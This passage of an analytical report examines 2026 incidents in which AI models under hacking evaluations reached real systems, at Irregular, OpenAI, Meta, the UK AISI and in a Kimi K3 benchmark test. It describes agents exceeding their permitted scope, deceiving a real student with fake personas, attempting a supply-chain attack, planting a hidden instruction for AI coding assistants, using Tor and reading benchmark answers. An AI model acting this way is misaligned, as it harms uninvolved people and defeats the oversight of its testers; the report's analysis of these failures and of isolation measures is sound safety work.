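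Stronger hints made Mythos 5 more likely to state that its surroundings might be real, but no less likely to proceed. It abandoned the upload to PyPI only when its input included a line explicitly identifying the host as live and on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. Reminding it of the permitted targets stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if three turns had passed.

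Mythos 5 and the research model treated the internet as fake, whereas Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but thought it had permission to attack. The early Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated either, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. These mistakes needed different corrections. Telling a model that the internet is real would do little if it already knows this and believes the organisers have approved the attack.

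### What OpenAI and Meta disclosed

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during tests. OpenAI had expected the tests to be cut off from the internet and had told its models that they were. In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited a basic weakness in the website there. It then found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI did not name the model. Based on Irregular's ongoing investigation, OpenAI reported no known effect beyond the site's own data.

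Meta gave fewer details. In a statement of 5 August, quoted in Hamit (2026), *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Meta named neither the model nor the victim, said that it had learned of the breach from Irregular, and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* adds that, according to The Information's unnamed sources, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the victim's internal environment. If the model did alter that environment, the harm went beyond unauthorized viewing.

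US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on 7 August that misconfigurations with testing partners were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". She asked what the misconfiguration was, whether the task could be solved as designed, and whether anyone at Meta had watched the tests as they ran. She also referred to the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access, which is accurate for OpenAI's internal test but misleading for Irregular's, where the connection was already open.

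News coverage blurred the same distinction. Axios added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, explaining that the models had not escaped their environment. Johnson (2026) still has the word "escape" in its headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular denies that any model broke out of a sandbox, and all three developers' accounts agree.

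### Irregular's account of a single scenario

Irregular's postmortem is less convincing on the extent of the problem. It says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", and that the disclosures that followed Anthropic's were about the same underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents". It then focuses on the matching domain name, which it attributes to human error. The company normally checks that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but it says that the real domain was not widely known and its initial review missed the connection.

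Anthropic's report contradicts the single-scenario claim. It states that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the details support this. A matching name explains why Opus 4.7 attacked a particular company, but not why Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI or why the research model scanned its neighbours. The January incident happened in yet another challenge.

More charitably, Irregular may have meant only that one scenario, the one with the matching name, had affected several of its customers. Irregular says that different models attacked the domain on a limited number of occasions and that this involved a few customers. OpenAI's description fits this reading well. Meta's is too brief to tell whether it fits, although Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Even on this reading, the postmortem leaves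 two of the incidents that Anthropic had already disclosed largely unexplained.

All the incidents involved internet access, and Irregular attributes most of the issues to internet access controls. Disabling the scenario with the unlucky name would have protected one company but left the other scenarios able to reach everyone else.

Critics made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He also found three explanations of the name match that could not all be the actual cause: a failed check, an obscure domain that was hard to find, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test has been designed. The first two are compatible, since a check can fail because a domain is obscure.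 But obscurity is a weak excuse, because anyone can look up whether a domain exists, even an obscure one.

The most damaging criticism, made in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), was that the postmortem of 14 August omits the number of tests that ended in an attack on something real. It gives only a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That rate is plausible, since Anthropic first counted six such runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But readers can't calculate a total from it unless Irregular also discloses how many simulations it ran. The developers have disclosed at least nine such runs, seven from Anthropic and at least one each from OpenAI and Meta.

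Irregular may have said so little to protect its customers' confidential test results, but an overall total would not have revealed much about any one of them. All three had also admitted to an incident by the time it published its postmortem, which it says it delayed until all the relevant customers had commented publicly.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic's diagnosis changed over the summer. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that the models had received false information about their environment and had arguably acted reasonably on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added that the models themselves had failed in two ways. Their reasoning favoured convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The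 September assessment confirmed both failures and withdrew the July claim. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

The strongest evidence for the later view is that models behave very differently in the same situation. Anthropic built a simulated hacking test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for another model, Sonnet 5. An open connection alone cannot explain these differences. The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly believed the test was a simulation.

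Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another version without them. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it has not found a single root cause.

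Irregular disagrees, saying the name-match incident shows nothing notable about any particular model because most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. That argument is about ability, while Anthropic's results concern willingness, which varies a great deal between models of similar ability.

The operational explanation is still true but incomplete. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in sealed environments, which protect outsiders from reckless models as well as careful ones. The alignment findings show that little else protected outsiders when the environments were not sealed. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR's November report on Anthropic is separate from this inquiry, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

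### One supplier, several developers

Few organisations can do Irregular's work. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who heads the software start-up Von AI, named only two others with comparable technical ability, METR and the testing company Apollo Research. His comment appears in 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting. Competing developers therefore send their most capable unreleased models to the same few testers, and a mistake in one tester's environment can affect several developers at once.

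When developers share a supplier, a connection left open is open to every model the supplier tests, so failures occur together and the same outsider can suffer repeatedly. By Irregular's account, models from several customers attacked the domain with the matching name. Each developer could regard its own part as a rare accident, but the website's owner had to deal with all of them. Sharing a supplier does not necessarily increase the total number of accidents, however. If three developers each built their own environment, each could leave a connection open, and OpenAI's internal test did far more damage than any known run at Irregular.

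A shared supplier also passes warnings between its customers. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has said that it noticed anything before Irregular told it. But these warnings depended on Anthropic having checked, which it did only because OpenAI had disclosed an unrelated incident elsewhere.

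Any of the customers could have tested the connection before sending a model. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Since April it had been running a company-wide programme to harden its own systems and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The programme protected Anthropic's models and data, whereas a leak from Irregular's environment would mostly harm third parties.

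Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to some outside testers, developers now give them days instead of weeks with a new model. Irregular's usual turnaround of two to three days suggests similar pressure, and every customer benefits from the speed. A customer that insisted on a slower, more thorough check would delay its own release, while its competitors would also benefit from the safer environment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they will continue to work with Irregular.

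## The UK AI Security Institute's test on the open internet

On 25 July 2026, a day after Anthropic found the first break-ins from Irregular's environments, AISI began its own hacking test. Over the next three days, the agents invented people, wrote to real software developers under false names and tried to get harmful code into a public software project. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they did not need to break out or find a connection left open by mistake.

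To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in total. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, these were two versions of a range called "Doing Life", and each agent worked in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with standard hacking tools. The virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but there was no comparable barrier between the agents and everybody else's systems. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

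AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The number of runs is a better guide than the number of actions, because most of the 19 were steps in one agent's sustained effort. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models never did in their 44 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that AISI did not name those five, so it is hard to say whether they were better behaved or less able.

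### A real project mistaken for part of the exercise

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 needed a way into the simulated network, so it searched the public internet for words connected with the range's fictional setting. By coincidence, the search led to a real GitHub project and two developers who had nothing to do with AISI. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a developer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen in its sandbox, in a stored list of recent address look-ups. This match seemed to confirm that the project was connected to the range.

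The agent concluded from this that a machine inside the range would automatically install the project's next release, so it could break in by getting harmful code into that release. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim already trusts. If the agent had got the code into the release, the code would have gone to the project's real users, and the agent would have been no closer to its flag.

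The agent first had to get past the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. It opened a GitHub account and submitted malicious code hidden in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It also sent five file transfers under invented names. Two carried harmful files, and the agent used the other three to urge the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the transfers. On the page of another project by the same developer, the agent added an instruction for AI coding assistants to download and run its program. The instruction was hidden from human visitors, but the assistants would read it.

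### The student who spotted the code

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, posted a warning that the proposed change contained malware. He told Reuters (2026) that he had gone to GitHub after more than 20 failed internship applications, to build a portfolio by helping with other people's projects.

The agent denied the accusation. It then used a second account to pose as an engineer in Germany who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to post this second opinion a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would look independent. The agent also edited its earlier posts and its code, and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing.

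Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He had tested the code in an isolated container, and he asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to check his conclusion. The agent was briefly able to run commands inside the container, but it did not escape or obtain any credentials. Demir stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

In its summary of the case, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code and mentions a member of the public only later. In Reuters' account, Demir found the malware and the maintainer then agreed with him. The difference matters because, although every project has a maintainer, few have an outsider with the time to read other people's proposed changes. AISI itself says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

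AISI also reports no evidence of real-world harm, which is right if harm means stolen data or damaged systems. But the British government body's test drew Demir, a student in Texas, into a public argument with two people who did not exist, and for a while led him to think he might be in the wrong. If he had backed down, he would have appeared to have made false accusations on the site where he was trying to impress employers. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the case had crossed the line "from autonomous hacking to interactive deception".

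Deception also damages trust, which replacing passwords doesn't restore. Volunteers who maintain public software rely on quick checks, such as looking at a contributor's history or a second user's approval, to decide which changes deserve a closer look. Gooding observes that an agent could generate and coordinate all of these signals. A maintainer who has learned this will probably trust real newcomers, such as Demir, less.

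### Accounts passed from run to run

In another run, Mythos 5 published a login token for its GitHub account so that its malicious code could receive commands through the site. Agents in other runs found the token and took over the account. They also left one another operating instructions in a shared repository. In the most serious run, according to Willison, the agent left a fake automated message for the next AI agent, describing its own change as approved.

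AISI had kept these runs separate, as OpenAI had tried to do with its containers. OpenAI's agents came into contact through the company's own package service, which it could take offline, whereas AISI's agents did so through a public website. Anyone else who found the token could also have taken over the account. Separating the virtual machines more strictly would not have helped while they could all reach GitHub.

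The run in which the agent published the token also came closest to spreading code through a large company's systems. The agent placed malicious files in repositories that GitHub's automatic update service processes, and its code ran in at least 53 containers operated by GitHub. AISI found no sign that it got any further. When GitHub suspended the account, the agent appealed, posing as a human. SC Media adds that agents opened hidden routes from the test environment to make the malicious tools they were running there reachable from the public internet.

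None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. This is only limited reassurance, because an agent that already has internet access has little reason to attack the machine it is using.

### One hour after the alert

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the activity within minutes and found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

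The institute then suspended internal access to four models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the British cybersecurity agency, the same day. Staff later reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. They worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had interacted with.

That was quick compared with the other cases. OpenAI's test ran for six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and Irregular's environments exposed outsiders for about six months. But the hour is counted from the alert, and the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July. Demir probably noticed the attack before AISI did, since the agent had time after his warning to rewrite its code and bring in a second account. The alert came from general security monitoring and depended on an agent choosing a conspicuous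 way to hide its traffic. An agent that had signed up to GitHub without trouble and used an ordinary connection might have continued until its run ended. AISI has since promised monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

### The wrong prompt

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* lists five possible contributing factors from AISI's technical report. The most specific is that agents on the newer, harder range mistakenly received the prompt written for the older one. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this prompt put the intended entry point off limits, so an agent that followed its instructions could not have solved the exercise.

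This fits what happened at OpenAI and Irregular, where agents also turned to outsiders once the permitted route had closed. The agent seems to have looked for a stranger's software because its prompt ruled out the machine it was supposed to attack, which may explain why the worst two runs went as far as they did. But AISI acknowledges that agents behaved similarly in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. So the mistake can't explain all ten runs, and correcting it would not have made the test safe.

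Difficulty in general explains even less. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a later AISI study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which had a clearly specified target and opened with a summary of failed attempts. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider ranged from 0% to 60%.

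| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver harmful code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
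| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column makes some of the low scores less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might deliver one if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because it ran out of room for text in most of its runs.

The good scores of the newer Anthropic models are uncertain for a different reason. These models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Their behaviour may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may not carry over to a real network. All eight models ran without cyber classifiers. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026),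 a separate AISI report, says these filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

### No rule about the internet

AISI had not told the agents which uses of the internet it prohibited, or that they should not deceive people. It says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The runs that stayed within bounds lacked them too, so the omission can't explain why ten runs went wrong and 112 did not. It could still have been a necessary condition, but that depends on whether a written rule would have stopped Mythos 5.

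Järviniemi and colleagues came close to testing this. During a long run, the model periodically replaces its record with a summary because the full text has become too long for it to handle. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 statements suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the outside world.

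With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking. With all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 trials. Most of the attacks stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

The researchers are right to find those three trials concerning, but the other 22 bear on what AISI could have done. The prohibition stopped the model 88% of the time, whereas sixteen facts about the situation never stopped it. The prohibition might well have worked better in the opening prompt, where evaluators normally put such rules. In Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7, an explicit ban from the operator also ended the model's engagement with the real company. So AISI's omission of such a ban probably mattered a good deal.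 Still, a rule that fails in one trial out of eight is no substitute for a closed connection when an evaluator runs a model dozens of times.

### What Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer

In August AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting on real people. In its reasoning, the agent seemed to recognise the real world at some points and to treat everything as part of the exercise at others. The summaries made this worse. The one from the serious run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and surroundings, so the agent kept rereading its own guess as if it were an established fact. Järviniemi and colleagues had to replace this wording before they could begin their experiments.

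They also asked the models directly whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took a project file containing instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026, a mistake it had also made before publishing its package on PyPI. In 17%, it argued that a responsible exercise would never direct an attack at an outsider, so the maintainer could not be one and the attack was acceptable.

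By contrast, fewer than 1% of its answers cited the maintainer's absence from the list of excluded systems, so it does not seem to have thought it was exploiting a gap in the rules.

All the bad arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model they tested. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish its task. Anthropic had found the same bias in its own incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded this bias, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to show this.

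Of AISI's possible explanations, the model's character best fits the distribution of the runs. It explains why Mythos 5 went out of scope about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test. But the problem isn't limited to one model. In the replays of the July incident, most of the other models also attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that a real person would be harmed. This finding depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the rest.

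### Was the outcome predictable?

The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents with no network sandboxing. Given that, and with the classifiers off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent and severity of the behaviour. It later declined interview requests from Scientific American and would not comment further to Reuters, so its defence is essentially the one in its original post.

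Part of that defence is that the risk of open access was acceptable with earlier models, and that AISI was too slow to revisit this judgement. The admission is fair. Four days before the runs began, on 21 July, AISI published its study of cheating in its cyber evaluations, which found that models that admitted to cheating often described it as allowed. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion the same day, so AISI had good reason to expect attacks on real systems.

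AISI had less reason to expect the model to invent people. The agents in the Hugging Face case attacked machines, and one of them had dropped a plan to write to a dataset's owner after another agent objected. AISI had never before seen a model aim social engineering at real people. Willison's criticism is therefore stronger for the attacks in general than for the deception.

Agents in 112 runs had the same connection and stayed within bounds, so open access does not make every agent attack. But evaluators run a model more than once. If each Mythos 5 run had an independent 21% chance of going out of scope, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one that did. The runs were not fully independent, since agents reused one another's accounts, but evaluators who run a model 43 times still need to plan for behaviour that is unlikely in any single run.

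AISI also argues that its settings "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations". This is well supported for the missing classifiers, since OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested without them, but less convincing for the open internet. OpenAI had tried to keep its internal test offline, and both OpenAI and Anthropic believed that Irregular's tests were sealed and told their models so. AISI's own practice also varied. It says that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents instructed to attack had the least restricted connection. It says it is now building these controls into its cyber ranges.

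Even an allow-list would have protected the maintainer only if it had restricted the use of GitHub, because GitHub hosted the maintainer's project as well as many hacking tools.

### METR's review

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope. METR had apparently not published anything from the review by the end of November. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is giving METR the transcripts and the relevant access.

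Until that review appears, the public account of the incident comes almost entirely from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which developed the model that caused most of the harm. The two worked closely on the follow-up, and a small number of researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. Reuters independently checked one part of the account using archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, and its findings agree with AISI's description.

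## Two tests that reached the internet without breaking into anyone's systems

Agents in two other tests reported in 2026 got onto the internet but didn't break into any outsider's systems. One published material nobody had asked for, and the other downloaded publicly available files. Both cases are much milder than the Hugging Face intrusion, so they are useful for working out when a test that has gone wrong begins to harm other people.

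### Mythos Preview's unrequested posts

Anthropic disclosed the first case in April 2026 in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a document on the model's test results and risks. Testers had put an early version of the model in a secured sandbox meant to reach only a few predetermined services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model gained broad internet access and sent the message. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the researcher received it unexpectedly while eating a sandwich in a park.

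The model then posted details of its escape on several hard-to-find public websites. Nobody had asked it to do this, and Anthropic described the posts as a concerning effort to demonstrate its success.

The user had told the model to get out, although Tech Newsday called the internet access unauthorised. The escape and the email were therefore within the scope of the test, and only the posts were outside it. The test also produced a valid result, since Anthropic learned that the model could leave a restricted environment. But the escape led to the real internet, where outsiders depended on the model doing only what it had been told. Tests of this ability don't have to carry that risk. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark designed to measure safely whether agents can break out of containers.

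The posts probably placed very little burden on the websites' owners. Any harm would have come from their content. If the escape relied on a flaw in software that other organisations use, the posts gave instructions to anyone who found them before a fix was available. Human security researchers usually avoid this by reporting a flaw privately first. The websites' obscurity reduced the risk but did not remove it, because agents also search obscure sites. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*, Anthropic said that the model did not access its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or internal systems. That is reassuring for Anthropic, but other users of the same software could still be at risk.

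### Who ran the Kimi K3 test

The American start-up Frontier Security reported the second case on 6 August 2026. It had been testing the defensive security skills of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in July. K3 examined its network connection and found that it could reach GitHub, although the sandbox blocked most other websites. It downloaded the benchmark's official repository and read the solution there instead of solving the task. Paganini (2026) quotes Frontier's report at length in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*.

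Frontier ran the test independently, using sandbox software that AISI gives away (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some coverage misreported this. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, wrote that AISI operated the environment, and the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, wrongly placed the test in the UK.

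Frontier may have contributed to the confusion, because the web address of its post describes K3 as breaking the UK AISI's benchmark evaluations. *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out* (2026) includes that address. AISI and CAISI's joint test of K3 in July was a separate exercise.

Frontier's test used Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for building and running AI evaluations. Frontier described the access to GitHub as a leak in the sandbox and said that it had not intentionally enabled internet access. According to Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect.

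The test reached the internet through an entry on an allow-list. Paganini reports that the list was meant for package maintenance and included PyPI, Debian's package servers and GitHub. Somebody had therefore permitted GitHub on purpose. This is consistent with Frontier's statement if the company did not know what was on the list, or did not think of software downloads as internet access.

Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, adds that Frontier believed it was using the default settings for this type of evaluation. Callahan also reports that Inspect uses no sandbox unless the user chooses one, and that the container configuration Inspect can generate restricts internet access. If so, the list probably came from the benchmark's own files or Frontier's set-up, not from Inspect's general defaults.

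AISI is right that whoever runs a test has to check it. Frontier could have found the opening before the first run by trying to reach GitHub from inside the sandbox, which is how K3 found it. Frontier's argument for stricter defaults is also reasonable. AISI offers Inspect to everyone, including small teams without a network specialist, and some of those teams will assume that a framework from a government security institute blocks internet access unless they allow it.

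### An invalid result and harm to outsiders

K3's download invalidated the test result. A correct answer normally shows that a model can solve a security problem, but here it showed only that the model could download the solution. Frontier warned that other models with similar access had probably found the same shortcut, in which case published scores on such benchmarks may be too high.

That warning is plausible because cheating is common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model in AISI's July study sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took a forbidden or out-of-scope step to complete its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

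K3's shortcut did almost no harm to outsiders. GitHub sent a copy of some public files that anyone can download, and the benchmark's maintainers lost nothing confidential. The OECD's monitor classed the case as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had occurred. By contrast, Paganini mentions a tracking site called Felony Bench that lists Moonshot alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which groups the download of public files with the theft of a database.

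An invalid result and harm to outsiders can occur separately. K3's test result was invalid, but nobody outside the test was harmed. Mythos Preview's test may have put outsiders at risk even though its result was valid. In OpenAI's internal test, the agents both cheated and broke into another company. An evaluator who looks only for suspicious scores could miss a case like Mythos Preview's, and one who relies on complaints from outsiders would not learn of a case like K3's.

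A reasonable rule is that an agent should not take or use anything its owner has not offered, or expose people to a risk they have not accepted. K3 followed this rule, because GitHub offers public files to everyone. A website that accepts anonymous posts has offered the space, but people who use vulnerable software have not agreed to let anyone publish instructions for attacking it. The number of requests also matters, because one download barely burdens a website, but thousands of agents making the same request could overwhelm a small one.

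K3's good conduct towards outsiders may have been partly luck. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models were also trying to cheat on a benchmark and used at least three previously unknown flaws to do it. K3 found its solution in a public repository, so it had no reason to break into anything. The case doesn't show what K3 would have done if the repository had been private.

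Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, nevertheless said that K3 lacked the guardrails of other models and that this made it "a very good hacking model", according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The fact that K3 read a public answer is poor evidence for his claim, particularly since AISI has caught every model it tested trying to cheat.

The government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, provide better evidence. They found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to attack systems. But on a benchmark of 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3 seems to have attempted attacks when asked, but with much less ability than the models that caused the summer's intrusions.

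### Why a site for reading also accepts uploads

Permission to contact a site usually covers everything users can do there. GitHub and PyPI were presumably on the allow-list as places to download software, but anyone with a GitHub account can also publish files, comment on other people's work and propose changes to their code. PyPI accepts new packages as well as distributing existing ones. Because web traffic is normally encrypted, a basic network filter can identify which site an agent contacts but not whether the agent is downloading or uploading.

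K3's environment could reach GitHub and PyPI, which agents misused in more serious cases. AISI's agents posed as programmers on GitHub, and Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that an early version of Mythos Preview also posted internal code on GitHub as a public gist, a short file that is easy to share, although the user had not wanted it made public. The code belonged to the people running the model, but a gist could also expose an outsider's data.

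A short allow-list makes harmful uploads less likely but doesn't rule them out. An agent generally needs an account to upload anything, and a short list blocks email providers, which makes it harder to open an account because registration often requires an email address. But an agent can skip registration if it finds someone else's login token, and people leave valid tokens in public code and datasets, as OpenAI's agents discovered.

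A public upload can spread before anyone reacts. PyPI (2026) described attacks on two established packages, neither connected with an AI test. For Telnyx, the first report came 1 hour 45 minutes after the harmful upload, and the registry quarantined the package 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. For LiteLLM, 40–50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. Mythos 5's package ran on only 15 systems, probably because no real project depended on it. The agent in AISI's test tried to alter a project that already had users, which could have done far more damage through the same kind of website.

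### Tests that anyone can run

Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private, so it could limit the model to selected partners after seeing behaviour like this. Moonshot gave up that option with K3 by releasing the weights under a licence that lets other people run the model on their own machines (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

Few people own suitable machines. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 high-end AI chips, according to R&D World's *China's Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks*. But anyone can pay for access over the internet. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens the model read and $15 per million it wrote. At those prices, a run of 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's largest exercises, would have cost at most $1,500.

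Individuals are already running long hacking exercises with K3. In one, security researcher Matt Suiche's AI agent, Twinkle, spent 43 hours trying to rebuild another team's attack from scratch. According to the agent's write-up, K3 does not refuse security work, whereas the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have ended the project early. This may be legitimate research, but no developer reviewed the test environment, and nothing requires others who run such exercises to build a safe one.

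With a closed model, the developer can require safe conditions in the contract, switch its classifiers back on or cut off a tester's access, but only helps if it notices the problem. OpenAI's test continued for days after the intrusion, so press coverage of the K3 case was too generous to OpenAI when it suggested that the American companies could contain their incidents quickly. Still, OpenAI could stop every agent once it understood what was happening. Moonshot can write conditions into a licence, but it cannot see how people use their own copies of K3 or take those copies back. Companies that rent out access to K3 can set rules and disconnect customers, though a customer who dislikes the rules can look for another host.

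Public weights also make past incidents harder to find. Anthropic could find the break-ins from Irregular's environments because it had the transcripts of its own tests. No company has records of every test on K3. The public knows about Frontier's test because Frontier chose to publish it, and a tester whose agent had damaged someone else's system would have less reason to publish.

Public weights also have safety advantages. A tester with its own copy and enough chips can disconnect the whole laboratory from the internet, which is impossible with a model that runs on its developer's servers. Hugging Face also used a model with public weights to investigate the attack on its systems when commercial models refused to help.

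The K3 case fed into a debate over whether open-weight models need tighter regulation, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. The case alone is weak support for tighter regulation, because a closed model could have used the same opening. A better argument is that open-weight models will be able to do more with such an opening as they improve. In July, K3 completed AISI's simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 of 10 for the most capable closed models. AISI has warned, in a passage quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), that defenders have only a short time before today's leading hacking abilities "may become accessible without the same safeguards". A small team that made Frontier's mistake with an open-weight model with those abilities could cause an intrusion as serious as the one at Hugging Face, and the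 model's developer would have no way to stop it.

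## Isolating evaluations from real systems

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI, AISI, Anthropic and Irregular changed how they build tests or said they would. Their published plans contain eight measures to take before the first run. The table lists them in the order a tester would apply them when building an environment. The last two columns are judgments based on the public accounts, because nobody has repeated the tests with these measures in place, apart from some replays with altered prompts.

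| Measure | How it works | What it would probably have stopped | What it would not have stopped |
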